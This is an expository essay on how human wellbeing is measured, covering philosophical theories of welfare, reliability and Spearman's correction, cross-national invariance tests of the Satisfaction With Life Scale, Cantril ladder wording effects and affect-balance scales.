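# Cross-Cultural and Psychometric Agreement in Measures of Human Wellbeing

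## What wellbeing measures claim to measure, and what agreement between them means

Wellbeing, or welfare, is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Psychologists ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, what they felt yesterday, or whether they have a sense of purpose. Economists look at what people choose and what they can afford, and some build indices of what people are able to do. Philosophers argue about what these measures should track. By 2023, close to 90% of the countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, were also collecting data on life satisfaction in national household surveys, according to the OECD's (2025) guidelines on measuring subjective wellbeing.

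Wellbeing measures often agree, in that people who score high on one tend to score high on the others. How much we can conclude from this depends on the purpose of each measure and the type of agreement.

### What makes a life go well

Wellbeing means what is good for a person, not everything that is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* article illustrates the distinction with a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is good but not good for the painting. Similarly, a gift to charity may be morally good, and good for the people who receive it, but it may or may not make the giver's own life better. Philosophers also restrict the term to what is good for a person in itself, whereas money makes most lives better mainly through what it buys.

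Beyond this they disagree, and usually fall into three camps. Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain. The nearest measure is affect balance, which is pleasant feeling minus unpleasant feeling over a stated period. The standard objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that, for the rest of your life, would give you whatever experiences you thought best, without your knowing you were plugged in. Anyone who thinks plugging in would be bad for them seems to care about more than how life feels from the inside. Hedonists can reply that this reaction is a useful habit of mind but not a guide to the truth, since people who value their activities for their own sake tend to get more pleasure from them.

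Another group of theories ties wellbeing to what a person wants or approves of. It includes two theories that call for quite different data. On the life satisfaction theory, wellbeing depends on the person's own judgement of her life as a whole. Two instruments come close to measuring this: the Satisfaction With Life Scale (SWLS), five statements that people rate from 1 to 7, and the Cantril ladder, on which people place their life between 0, the worst possible, and 10, the best possible. On the desire theory, wellbeing depends on whether the things she wants come about, even if she feels nothing when they do. Economists take a similar approach. They found pleasure hard to measure and harder to compare between people, so they turned to preferences, which they could infer from choices and often price in money. The difficult case for desire theorists is John Rawls's brilliant mathematician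 who, fully informed about her options, wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns.

Objective list theorists think that some things, such as friendship or knowledge, are good for a person even if she neither wants nor enjoys them. Some follow Aristotle and add that these goods perfect human nature. Critics find the view elitist, though its defenders can reply that this wouldn't make it false. Two kinds of measure are close to this view. Eudaimonic scales cover purpose, growth, mastery and good relationships, while capability indices cover what people are really able to do and be, whether or not they choose it.

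Theories of wellbeing and the instruments used to measure it do not match exactly. The OECD, for instance, defines eudaimonia as a feeling that one is living well, but an Aristotelian would say a person can have that feeling and be mistaken.

Theories of wellbeing can disagree about how well the same person's life is going. *Empirical Relationships Among Five Types of Well-Being* (Margolis, Schwitzgebel and colleagues, 2021) gives three imagined examples. An underachieving sitcom enthusiast enjoys nearly every hour of the day but has few friends and makes nothing. A hedonist would call this a good life, and an objective list theorist would not. A self-flagellating monk is completely satisfied with a life that is unpleasant to live and outwardly unproductive. His life goes extremely well by the standard of life satisfaction, but badly by those of hedonism and objective list theory. A creative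 genius whom everybody loves has the goods on the objective list, but she is painfully dissatisfied because she falls far short of what she thinks she could have been, so her life goes badly by the standard of life satisfaction.

These cases show that the theories differ in meaning, but not how often a real person's life goes well by one theory and badly by another. If beloved geniuses are nearly always content, and people who enjoy their days nearly always have friends, then scores on all the measures will rise and fall together even though they measure different things. Adults' height and shoe size, for example, are different things but correlate strongly. Margolis and colleagues then surveyed real people and found correlations that were high but mostly well short of perfect.

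### Correlation, reliability and the latent factor

A correlation, written r, is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two sets of scores go together. If a group of people fill in two questionnaires, each person's two scores can be expressed as standard deviations above or below the average (a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of a score from the average). The correlation is the mean, across everyone, of the product of each person's two figures. It is 1 if people are exactly as far above or below average on one questionnaire as on the other, and 0 if there is no such tendency. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one set of scores that a straight-line prediction from the other would capture. Most social scientists would call an r of 0.70 strong, but it captures only 49% of the variation, leaving about half of the differences between people unpredicted.

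Because r is calculated from each score's distance from its questionnaire's own average, it doesn't show how high or low the scores are overall. If everybody's ladder score dropped by two points, the ladder's correlation with every other measure would not change.

Reliability is how well a measure agrees with itself. When Margolis and colleagues built a measure of desire fulfilment, they had 252 people online list the six things they most wanted in life and rate, from 1 to 7, how far they were fulfilling each. Two weeks later, 188 of them did it again, and their average ratings from the two sessions correlated at 0.78. Some of the gap between 0.78 and 1 may be real change, and the rest is random error, from a misread question or a bad morning. Researchers can also estimate reliability from a single session, by how strongly the answers to separate items correlate, and this method gave 0.85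 for the same measure. Both figures estimate the share of the variation in scores that is not random error. In the three studies that followed, the reliabilities of the multi-item wellbeing scales ranged from 0.77 to 0.96.

Random error hides agreement. It spreads the scores out without adding anything that the two measures have in common, so the observed correlation comes out lower than the correlation between the underlying quantities. It shrinks by a known factor, the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, and Charles Spearman's correction of 1904 simply divides by that factor:

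corrected r = observed r ÷ √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

If two scales with reliabilities of 0.85 and 0.80 have an observed correlation of 0.70, their disattenuated correlation is about 0.85. This is the observed correlation divided by the square root of the product of the reliabilities (√0.68, or about 0.82). Even if the two scales measured exactly the same thing, their observed correlation would be only about 0.82.

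A correlation corrected for unreliability is an estimate, and sometimes a poor one. Moss (2026), in *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations*, uses an older comparison of two self-concept questionnaires that 488 sixth-graders had completed. The observed correlation was 0.57 and the reliabilities were 0.56 and 0.55, which gives a corrected value of about 1.03, higher than any correlation can be. Moss objects that the usual margin of error treats the reliabilities as known when they are also estimates. Corrected values become less stable as reliability falls. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* simulated data from laboratory tests of self-control with a true correlation of 0.80, and the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72. Most wellbeing scales are much more reliable than those tests, so instability is less of a concern for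 them.

A more serious problem for wellbeing measures is that Spearman's formula assumes the errors in the two measures are unrelated. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* describes how other kinds of measurement error can inflate a correlation as well as deflate it. If a good mood on the day of the survey raises a person's answers on both scales, the observed correlation is already too high, and the correction raises it further.

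All this relies on the idea of a latent factor, an unobserved quantity that researchers infer from how several answers vary together. Alexandrova and Haybron (2016), in *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, use the SWLS as their example. When Ed Diener and his colleagues introduced the scale in 1985, a single factor accounted for 66% of the variation in the answers to its five statements. This is a good reason to add the five answers into one score, but a much weaker reason to believe they have a single cause, since, as Alexandrova and Haybron stress, the factor "explains" the answers only in the sense of summarising them.

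Researchers have to interpret what a factor represents, and new evidence can change their interpretation. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes a hypothetical investigator who finds that tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and similarities share one large factor. He concludes that intelligence is skill with words, but has to reconsider when a coloured-block puzzle, explained in mime, also strongly reflects that factor. The interpretation of a general factor in wellbeing answers is open to the same kind of revision, since the factor might be wellbeing or a tendency to answer questionnaires positively.

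### How psychologists validate a measure

Cronbach and Meehl were writing about attributes that have no agreed yardstick. They used the word "construct" for an attribute that psychologists postulate in people and expect to show up in test performance. To argue that a test measures a construct, an investigator has to set out a network of expected relations and check them. Their example is a test of proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they have failed a psychology exam, and 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense they are. The scores have almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which makes it unlikely that the test really measures academic ambition, as a sceptic might suggest. The argument depends on the whole pattern of correlations, in which those near zero matter as much as the high ones.

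People first judged temperature by touch, and they came to trust mercury thermometers because the readings broadly agreed with touch. Thermometers then proved so much more consistent than touch, and fitted the later theory of heat so well, that people trusted them over touch. Wellbeing research has only reached the first stage. It has many instruments that broadly agree with people's own judgements, but no theory yet that explains wellbeing as kinetic theory explains heat.

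In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) set out a procedure for checking patterns of agreement between measures. They placed reliability and validity on one continuum. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same thing by methods as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between attempts that use methods as different as possible. A good measure needs convergent validity, which means it agrees with other measures of the same thing, especially ones that work differently. It also needs discriminant validity, which means it does not correlate too highly with measures of things it is meant to differ from.

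To see both at once, an investigator has to measure several traits by several methods and compare all the correlations in one table. Campbell and Fiske did this with published data, and many of the measures did poorly. In one study from the 1930s, schoolchildren rated their classmates on courtesy and honesty, and also took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. Peer ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with peer ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with the association test's measure of courtesy. This suggests that most of the 0.74 came from the act of rating a classmate and little from courtesy or honesty. Agreement that comes from the method of measurement is called shared method variance.

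Most comparisons of wellbeing scales, like the one that produced the 0.74, have the same person answer both questionnaires, often in one sitting and on similar numbered scales. Other methods are less common. For the SWLS, Alexandrova and Haybron cite a correlation of 0.43 between the scores of 53 elderly people in Illinois and ratings from an extended interview. They call this adequate by the standards of the discipline, which suggests those standards are low. In *Is Well-being a Number?*, Alexandrova remarks that researchers mostly test wellbeing questionnaires against similar questionnaires or easily observed behaviour.

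Even with better methods, statistics alone could not settle which measures of wellbeing are valid. Nearly everything in this field correlates with nearly everything else, so two rival measures can both pass a validation test. Alexandrova and Haybron report that some researchers prefer life evaluations to measures of affect because life evaluations track income and good government more closely. Yet affect more closely tracks other things, such as whether people were treated with respect yesterday and had friends to count on. Which of these a measure should track depends on what wellbeing is, and a hedonist will answer that differently from a desire theorist. Cronbach and Meehl had recognized the general problem. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the evidence that convinces the second that a test is valid will convince the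 first that it is not.

### Four kinds of agreement

"The measures agree" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them may be poor evidence for the next.

Agreement can mean that people who endorse one item in a scale also endorse the others. A single factor in the Satisfaction With Life Scale (SWLS) shows this kind of agreement. It is easy to produce, because a psychologist who words the same statement five ways will get it every time. Cronbach and Meehl warned that high internal consistency may even lower validity, and measuring a broad attribute probably does require items that differ.

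Agreement between scales can mean that people who score high on life satisfaction relative to other respondents also score high on affect balance or purpose. Spearman developed his correction, and Campbell and Fiske their tables, for this kind of agreement. Shared method variance can make it look stronger than it is.

Agreement between two measures can mean that they rank countries in much the same order. These rankings use national averages, which remove most of the differences between individuals. For example, income and cheerfulness could be unrelated within each of a hundred countries, while people in richer countries were more cheerful on average. The two national rankings would then agree closely, but knowing a person's income would not help predict whether she was more cheerful than others in her country.

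Agreement can also mean that cultures share an idea of what a good life is. Scores alone cannot show this, because two populations might give the same average answer on the Cantril ladder while one pictures the top rung as prosperity and the other as a family at peace. To find out, researchers have to ask people what they consider a good life, or study how they use the words for it.

Measures of wellbeing agree to a considerable extent in all these ways, even though different disciplines built them, on different theories and in different countries. According to the argument examined here, the best explanation is that they all measure the same real thing. If so, any observer who studied human lives closely enough, including an AI system, would arrive at the concept of welfare.

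## Life satisfaction

Three of the five statements in the Satisfaction With Life Scale (SWLS) are about the respondent's present life: that it is close to their ideal in most ways, that its conditions are excellent, and that they are satisfied with it. The other two are about the past: that they have so far got the important things they want in life, and that they would change almost nothing if they could live it over.

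The Cantril ladder is a single question. People picture a ladder whose top is the best life possible for them and whose bottom is the worst, and say which step they are on now. Many surveys use a plainer question, in which people rate how satisfied they are with their life as a whole these days from 0 to 10.

To answer any of these, a person has to compare her life with a standard. *Measurement Invariance of the Satisfaction with Life Scale Across 26 Countries* describes life satisfaction as a comparison of one's current state with one's own standard of what is appropriate or desirable. The respondent supplies that standard, which on the SWLS is mostly her own ideal and on the ladder is the best and worst lives she thinks possible for her. A man who has everything he asked for might therefore give every SWLS item a seven, the top score, and still put himself on the seventh rung of the ladder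 because he can picture a better life. In the 1985 study that introduced the SWLS, its scores correlated 0.62 and 0.66 with answers to the ladder, according to the psychology blog Replication Index, so each measure accounts for about 40% of the variation in the other. The blog attributes the rest to random error, but evidence on the ladder's wording, discussed below, suggests that this is only part of the reason.

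People can only judge their lives as they believe them to be. Suppose a woman's husband is unfaithful, her business partner is stealing from her and her friends mock her, but she never learns of any of it. She loves her life and gives every statement a 7, for the maximum score of 35. On the simplest version of the life satisfaction theory, her life could hardly be going better. On the desire theory it is going badly, because she wanted a faithful husband and not just the belief that she had one. She sincerely but wrongly agrees that she has got the important things she wants. Reliability checks would not detect the mistake, since she would give the same answers two weeks later. A defender of the life satisfaction theory can reply that only an informed judgement counts, but a questionnaire records the judgement people actually make. How far this distorts survey averages depends on how many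 people are badly mistaken about their own lives, and nobody can work that out from the same surveys.

### What it takes to compare two countries

Comparing life satisfaction across countries raises a different problem, which is whether the same answer means the same thing in each. Psychologists approach it by writing the answer to each statement as

answer = intercept + loading × latent satisfaction + error

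Latent satisfaction is the factor that the five answers are supposed to share. Its zero point is arbitrary, and here it is set at the level of the average person in a reference country. The intercept is the answer expected from someone whose latent satisfaction is zero. The loading is how many points the answer rises when latent satisfaction rises by one unit. The error is whatever else affected the answer.

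Measurement invariance means that this equation is the same in every group, and researchers test for it in steps. Configural invariance requires only that the five answers reflect a single factor in every group, whatever the loadings and intercepts. Metric invariance also requires the loadings to match. An extra unit of satisfaction then changes the answer to a given question by the same amount in every country, and researchers can compare how strongly satisfaction is associated with, say, income. Scalar invariance also requires the intercepts to match, so that equally satisfied people give the same answers on average wherever they live. Researchers need this to compare national averages.

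Suppose two countries, A and B, are equally satisfied on average, with a mean latent score of 0 in both, and every loading is 1. In A, the intercepts for all five statements are 4.5, so the average score per statement is 4.5. In B, four of the intercepts are also 4.5, but the fifth is 2 because people there think it arrogant to claim that they would change almost nothing about their lives. B's average is therefore (4 × 4.5 + 2) ÷ 5, or 4.0. A ranking would put B half a point below A, though its people are just as satisfied. The lower intercept would not affect correlations within B.

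An analyst could detect this because the odd statement stands out against the other four, but could not detect a habit that affected all five equally. If modesty took half a point off every answer in B, each intercept there would be 4.0, and an average person would answer 4.0 + 1 × 0 = 4.0. The answer would be the same if B had A's intercepts of 4.5 and its people were half a unit less satisfied, since 4.5 + 1 × (−0.5) = 4.0. The analyst cannot tell from the five answers which explanation is right. So even a scale that passes every test of invariance may give misleading national averages if people in some countries are more reluctant to praise their lives.

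### The record across countries

Until recently the SWLS had a poor record on tests of measurement invariance. In *Life satisfaction around the world*, Swami, Stieger and colleagues (2025) summarise a review of studies published between 1985 and 2016, in which 10 of 11 cross-national studies reached only configural or metric invariance. Each of the scale's five statements had proved problematic in at least one study. Scalar invariance held in one of nine comparisons between age groups and eight of 14 between men and women.

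Most of these studies covered two or three countries, but some suggest why intercepts differ. According to Jang and colleagues, the psychologist Shigehiro Oishi compared American and Chinese students in 2006 and found that the Chinese students agreed less with the two statements about the past. He attributed this to East Asians' tendency to play down their accomplishments out of modesty. Jang and colleagues add that people in a society that prizes constant self-improvement may judge their past actions by a standard they have since raised.

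Jang and colleagues' study used data from 7,004 managers in 26 countries, collected in 15 languages between about 2003 and 2005. Configural and metric invariance held, but scalar invariance did not. The statements about being close to one's ideal and being satisfied had similar intercepts across countries, but the other three statements did not. Age explained a little of this variation. In countries where the managers were older, they agreed more strongly that they had got the important things they wanted than their overall satisfaction would predict.

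When scalar invariance fails, researchers often settle for partial scalar invariance. They hold the intercepts equal for the statements that seem to work the same way in every country, let the other intercepts vary, and estimate each country's average satisfaction from that model. By convention, two statements with equal intercepts are enough. Jang and colleagues ranked the countries this way and found that the ranking correlated 0.95 with the ranking from raw scores, which suggests that unequal intercepts distort country rankings less than the failed tests might imply. The corrected ranking, however, assumes that the two chosen statements do work the same way everywhere. If modesty lowers the answers to both in some countries, the correction does not remove that bias.

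Swami and colleagues ran by far the largest test. Working with 253 scientists, they collected SWLS answers from 56,968 people in 65 nations and 40 languages between November 2020 and February 2022, as part of a survey about body image and nature. Six nations used more than one language, which made 72 national groups. One factor fitted the answers in every group. Metric invariance held only approximately. Forcing the loadings to be equal lowered a standard fit index, on which 1 is perfect, from 0.983 to 0.961, slightly more than the usual allowance of 0.020. Scalar invariance failed across the national groups. Forcing the intercepts to be equal as well lowered the index to 0.853, a drop about ten times the allowance for that step. Scalar invariance held comfortably across gender and age groups.

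Even on its own, the metric result lets researchers compare what is associated with satisfaction in different places. Within nations, people who felt more financially secure than others of their age were also more satisfied, with a standardised association of 0.30. Financial security accounted for about 9% of the differences in satisfaction between individuals. Being married or in a committed relationship accounted for a further 1%, and whether people lived in a city or the country made practically no difference.

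To compare averages, Swami and colleagues used the alignment method. It starts from the configural model, in which every group has its own loadings and intercepts, and searches for the group averages that make the differences in loadings and intercepts between groups as few and as small as possible. The method assumes that most statements work the same way in most places. This is reasonable when exceptions are rare, and the usual rules of thumb allow exceptions in up to 20% or 25% of the parameters. Here each statement's intercept failed to match in 25 to 34 of the 72 groups, or at least a third of them. Only seven groups had matching loadings and intercepts on all five statements. Swami and colleagues therefore used the method mainly to choose which statements to hold equal, and chose the same two as Jang and colleagues.

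Their main result is partial scalar invariance in all but three national groups. They left out Iraq and Nigeria, which fitted the common model worst, and the Arabic-language sample from the United Arab Emirates, where the scale's reliability was only 0.47. For the remaining groups, they required equal intercepts only for the statements about life being close to one's ideal and being satisfied with life. Even this reduced fit by 0.014 on the same index, more than their cut-off of 0.010, although they judged the result good enough. They still advise against comparing nations on raw SWLS scores and urge caution with the corrected ones.

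The samples also call for caution. Researchers recruited whoever they could reach in the community, mostly online, and did not record how many people declined. The table of samples lists the Japanese sample, which ranked near the bottom for satisfaction, as entirely women, and the English-language sample from the Philippines as entirely men. Africa, Central Asia, the Caribbean and Central America have little coverage. Through an oversight, 17 groups answered on a 5-point scale, which the analysts had to convert. People who fill in online surveys tend to have schooling and internet access in common, whatever their country, so the SWLS may well look more uniform among them than it would among other people in their countries.

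Language seems to matter as well as nationality. In all six countries that used more than one language, scalar invariance failed between the language versions, although it came close in China, Canada and India. Differences between the samples may explain some of this, since the average age of the Chinese samples ranged from 20 in Cantonese to 35 in Mandarin. But some of the statements are also hard to translate exactly. The statement about "excellent" conditions was the most troublesome. Swami and colleagues suggest that the word has different connotations in different places, or that people in some cultures can be satisfied without wanting excellence.

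### Three language groups in Namibia

In *Life satisfaction in three Namibian cultures*, published in October 2026, Hopwood, Son and colleagues analysed SWLS answers collected in 2019 from 1,912 Namibian adults. Online surveys rarely reach people like these. The sample consisted of 678 speakers of Oshiwambo, a Bantu language, in the rural north, where many people farm for subsistence; 645 speakers of Khoekhoe, an unrelated click language; and 589 people who answered in English in and around the capital, Windhoek. Interviewers read the questions aloud to the Oshiwambo and Khoekhoe speakers, because many people who speak these languages every day seldom read them.

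The statement about living one's life over had a loading close to zero among the Oshiwambo speakers, so their answers to it were almost unrelated to their answers to the other four statements. It was also weak in the other two groups. Hopwood and colleagues point out that "live my life over" is an English idiom that describes a very odd prospect to a listener unfamiliar with it. The translators had struggled with the statement, and participants took longer to answer it and asked the interviewers more questions. But translation doesn't fully explain the problem, since the statement was also weak among people who answered in English.

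Without that statement, the scale's reliability rose in all three groups, and the remaining four statements passed the tests of both metric and scalar invariance. However, one measure of misfit was 0.13 for the Oshiwambo group and 0.12 for the English group, above the study's cutoff of 0.08.

| Group | Correlation of satisfaction with income | Correlation of satisfaction with health |
|---|---|---|
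| Khoekhoe | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| English | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Oshiwambo | 0.15 | 0.07 |

Among the Oshiwambo speakers, satisfaction had only a weak link with income and no clear link with self-rated health. Random error probably doesn't explain this, because the four-statement scale was slightly more reliable in this group than in the others. Hopwood and colleagues suggest that where people live on family homesteads on communal land, their standing depends less on earnings and more on relationships and duties to the community. That may be right, but the survey did not measure those things. The correlation with income may also be small because a third of the Oshiwambo speakers reported no income and another quarter reported no more than 500 Namibian dollars a month. Correlations tend to be smaller when most people are bunched at one end of the range.

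The English group also scored almost a point higher than the other two on the 7-point scale. Its members were better educated and better paid, so they may well have been more satisfied. But they were also the only ones who answered on paper, and people may give different answers aloud to an interviewer.

The SWLS seems to have performed even worse among the Himba, another people of rural Namibia. Hopwood and colleagues describe the scale's reliability in the country as generally adequate, with one exception, Martin and Cooper's study of 88 younger Himba adults. They suggest that the scale may work less well in groups that are culturally further from the Western industrialised societies where psychologists developed it. The good results in Windhoek, the failed statement in the rural north and the poor reliability among the Himba fit this suggestion, but 88 people are too few to establish it.

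### What people think about when they answer

The tests so far use only the numbers people give, but researchers can also ask people what they had in mind. Nilsson, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2024) did this in *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth*. They randomly assigned each of 1,581 adults in the United Kingdom to one of five versions of the question. The first was the standard ladder. The second left out the ladder, and the third also left out the description of the scale as running from bottom to top. The fourth and fifth left out both and replaced the best possible life with the happiest or the most harmonious one. After answering, people described in their own words what the top of the scale meant to them.

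When people saw the standard ladder question, 17.3% of the words they used were in standard dictionaries of terms for power and money. The share was 11.3% without the ladder, and 7.0% when the words "bottom" and "top" were also removed. It was about 5% when the question asked about the most harmonious life instead of the best possible one. People who saw the ladder wrote more about being rich and successful. Those who saw the same question without it still mentioned money, but more often as a source of security and comfort, and they wrote more about health and family. Scores on the standard ladder also had a stronger standardised association with people's sense of their own social rank (0.54) than scores on the two versions that dropped the ladder but still asked about the best possible life (0.43 for both).

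Because the versions were assigned at random, the difference between them must come from the wording. The image of a ladder affects people's answers in a way that has little to do with how satisfied they are, and random error cannot explain this effect. This doesn't make the ladder a measure of status, since more than four fifths of the words were about other things. All the participants also lived in one rich country.

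Nilsson and colleagues also asked people which level they would like to be at. Fewer than a third chose the top rung, even though it is defined as the best possible life for the person answering. The average preferred rung was 8.4, compared with 8.9 for the same question without the ladder. Either many people do not want the best life available to them, or, more plausibly, they do not read the top of the ladder as the researchers intend. Even in the other versions of the question, most people chose a level below 10.

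*Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril's Ladder* (Padgett, Felton and colleagues, 2026) compares the ladder with the plain satisfaction question, using answers from 197,036 people in 22 countries. In every country, the satisfaction question had a higher average correlation than the ladder with 11 other questions, on topics such as happiness, health, purpose and relationships. For close relationships, the average correlation was 0.46 for the satisfaction question and 0.36 for the ladder. The authors had expected the ladder to correlate more strongly with answers about money, but the two were nearly equal, at 0.34 for the satisfaction question and 0.33 for the ladder. The ladder image cannot explain the gap, because interviewers in this survey told people to think of the ladder for the satisfaction question too. Some of the gap may arise because the satisfaction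 question belongs to the same 12-question index as the 11 other questions.

The preprint *What Cognitive Interviews Reveal about Life Satisfaction Measurement* reports on interviews with 100 UK residents about how they used a life satisfaction scale. Their accounts broadly supported earlier validations of such scales, but not three assumptions that analysts often make about the scores. Respondents rarely described the steps of the scale as equal in size. They used the scale differently from one another, and many never used the top of it. Major shocks also appeared to change what the points meant to them, so a 7 from before a bereavement, for example, might not mean the same as a 7 from after it.

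In the equation, these people seem to have had their own intercepts and loadings, some of which changed during their lives. Invariance tests assign each statement a single intercept for a whole country. If these personal habits average out within each country, national comparisons can still be valid, but comparisons between two individuals, or of one person before and after a disaster, are less trustworthy.

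### One factor from similar statements

Tests in dozens of countries have found that a single factor underlies answers to the five SWLS statements. The scale's developers wrote a larger pool of statements, gave them to varied groups of people in the United States, and kept five that reflected one factor. This did not guarantee that the factor would reappear in 40 languages. Its reappearance means that people in very different places understand most of the statements, take them to be about much the same thing, and answer with some consistency. One of these conditions failed in the Oshiwambo speakers' answers to the statement about living life over.

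The five statements in the Satisfaction With Life Scale are close to being paraphrases of one another, and they remain so when translated well. Someone who agrees that she is satisfied with her life would sound inconsistent if she denied that it is close to her ideal. The statement least like the others, about living life over, is also the one most weakly tied to the scale's single factor. In Swami and colleagues' data, its standardised loading among women was 0.63, against 0.85 for the statement about one's ideal. We should therefore expect a single factor wherever people have an overall opinion of their lives and express it consistently. The loadings might match across countries even if people base that opinion on different things in each. Answers can also fit the model perfectly when people are mistaken about their lives, as when a woman who has been deceived about hers rates all five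 statements seven.

A single factor is more informative when the questions are less alike. In *Measurement Invariance of Personal Well-being Index (PWI-8) across 26 Countries*, Żemojtel-Piotrowska, Piotrowski and colleagues asked more than 5,500 university students to rate their satisfaction with eight parts of life, including health, safety, relationships, standard of living and religion. Someone can be happy with her health and unhappy with her finances, yet a single factor underlay the eight answers in every country, though in seven countries the simple model fitted poorly until the analysts adjusted it. Comparing averages was as difficult as with the SWLS. The analysts had to free 74 of the 208 intercepts to reach partial scalar invariance, and they concluded that raw scores could not be compared across countries. Overlap between the questions is a less plausible explanation for the common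 factor here, but the students rated all eight areas on the same scale, from not at all satisfied to totally satisfied, so part of what the answers share may be a general readiness to call oneself satisfied.

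## Affect balance

Affect balance is the measure closest to hedonism. People report only their pleasant and unpleasant feelings, not judgments of their lives, and the researcher subtracts the unpleasant from the pleasant. The result depends on which feelings the researcher asks about and over what period, and it is meaningful only if it makes sense to subtract one kind of feeling from the other.

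### From yes-or-no questions to smartphones

The social psychologist Norman Bradburn developed the first well-known measure of affect balance in the 1960s. According to *Homo Hedonimus* (2022), an essay on the blog Replication Index, it was meant to regularly track Americans' psychological wellbeing. Interviewers asked people whether they had experienced each of ten feelings at any time in the past few weeks. Five were pleasant, such as feeling on top of the world or proud because of a compliment, and five were unpleasant, such as feeling bored or upset because of a criticism. According to the World Database of Happiness, each yes counts as one point, and the score is the pleasant total minus the unpleasant total, which ranges from −5 to +5.

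Bradburn (1969), in *The Structure of Psychological Well-Being*, described wellbeing as the result of two almost completely unrelated dimensions, pleasant and unpleasant feeling. The number of pleasant feelings a person reported was a poor guide to the number of unpleasant ones. This surprised many psychologists, but the questions partly explain it. They asked about the past few weeks, which is long enough for someone to receive both a compliment and a criticism.

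Random error also made the relationship look weaker than it was. Watson, Clark and Tellegen (1988) point out in *Development and Validation of Brief Measures of Positive and Negative Affect* that the reliabilities of Bradburn's two scales were only 0.54 and 0.52 in later student samples. With reliabilities that low, Spearman's formula gives a correlation of only about −0.53 even between two exact opposites.

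Watson and colleagues offered a more reliable replacement, the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS). People rate from 1 to 5 how much they have felt each of 20 states. The positive words are attentive, interested, alert, excited, enthusiastic, inspired, proud, determined, strong and active. The negative ones include upset, hostile, scared, ashamed and nervous. Reliability was between 0.84 and 0.90, and the two scales correlated at only −0.12 to −0.23. This low correlation is partly a result of how Watson and colleagues chose the words. They picked ones that correlated strongly with one factor and hardly at all with the other, and dropped "delighted" because it was too closely related to negative affect.

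Diener, Wirtz and colleagues (2010), in *New Well-Being Measures*, objected that the PANAS covers only high-arousal (energised) feelings, so someone who felt happy, contented, grateful and loving would not score higher for it. Their alternative, the Scale of Positive and Negative Experience (SPANE), has six pleasant words and six unpleasant ones, half of them general terms such as "good" and "bad". People rate how often they felt each over the past four weeks, from 1 (very rarely or never) to 5 (very often or always).

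Suppose a woman gives these ratings:

- positive 4, good 4, pleasant 4, happy 4, joyful 3, contented 5, for a total of 24
- negative 2, bad 2, unpleasant 2, sad 2, afraid 1, angry 1, for a total of 10

Her affect balance is 24 − 10, or +14, on a scale from −24 to +24. The 689 students who first took the SPANE averaged 6.7.

Her score would change if the scale used excited, enthusiastic and active instead of happy, joyful and contented. She leads a quiet life and would rate these 1, 2 and 2, so her pleasant total would fall to 17 and her balance to +7. If the new words were calm, peaceful and relaxed, and she rated each 5, her balance would be +17. A livelier man with the same ratings on the other nine words might rate each energetic word 5 and the peaceful ones 1, 2 and 2, giving him +17 on the energetic version and +7 on the peaceful one. Which of them appears to have the better life therefore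 depends on which three words the scale uses.

All these scales rely on memory. Experience sampling mostly avoids this by asking people at random moments during the day how they feel. *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (Killingsworth, 2021) used smartphones to collect 1,725,994 such reports from 33,391 employed American adults. They answered "How do you feel right now?" on a continuous scale from "Very bad" to "Very good". This avoids having to choose emotion words, but it assumes that good and bad feelings are opposite ends of a single scale.

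Experience sampling is hard to do with representative samples, so most international data come from simpler questions. The polling company Gallup asks people yes-or-no questions about whether they experienced various feelings "during a lot of the day yesterday". In 2025, 38% of people worldwide reported worry and 26% sadness, according to Gallup's *State of the World's Emotional Health 2026* (2026). The annual World Happiness Report averages the answers to three of Gallup's positive questions and three of its negative ones. One of the positive questions is about learning or doing something interesting, which is not obviously a feeling. In the report's latest statistical chapter, *International evidence on happiness and social media*, Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues (2026) note that including this question slightly improves their prediction of countries' scores on the Cantril ladder. Including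 it also makes affect and life evaluation agree a little more than they otherwise would.

### Opposites or separate dimensions

The correlation between pleasant and unpleasant feeling varies considerably between measures. In *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, Kahneman and Deaton (2010) found an intermediate correlation in more than 450,000 responses to a daily Gallup survey in the United States.

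| Measure | What people reported | Correlation of pleasant with unpleasant feeling |
|---|---|---|
| PANAS (Watson and colleagues) | How far they felt mostly energised states, over periods from a moment to a year | −0.12 to −0.23 |
| Gallup questions (Kahneman and Deaton) | Whether they felt happiness and enjoyment, or worry and sadness, for much of yesterday | −0.38 |
| SPANE (Diener and colleagues) | How often they had general and specific feelings over four weeks | −0.60 |

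Random measurement error explains little of the gap between the PANAS and the SPANE. Correcting for it with Spearman's formula brings the SPANE correlation to about −0.71, but the lowest PANAS correlation only to about −0.27.

Arousal explains more of it. Feelings can be placed on a map where east is pleasant, west is unpleasant, north is energised and south is sluggish. Excitement is in the north-east, calm in the south-east, distress in the north-west and gloomy lethargy in the south-west. In an idealised version of this model, the correlation between two feelings is the cosine of the angle between them. Happiness and sadness, due east and due west, are 180 degrees apart and correlate at −1. Excitement and distress are 90 degrees apart, so they correlate at 0. Excitement and calm also correlate at 0, which is why the woman and the man above could swap places.

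On a map of feelings by pleasantness and arousal, the PANAS positive affect scale lies in the pleasant, high-arousal quarter and the negative affect scale in the unpleasant, high-arousal quarter. Watson and colleagues describe low positive affect as sadness and lethargy, and low negative affect as calm, which fits this map. They also acknowledge that other researchers describe the same data by pleasantness and arousal. Feldman Barrett and Russell argued in 1998 that pleasant and unpleasant feelings behave as opposites when researchers compare words that are true opposites and allow for measurement error. On this view, the low correlation between the PANAS scales is real, but the scales measure two kinds of energised feeling rather than opposite feelings.

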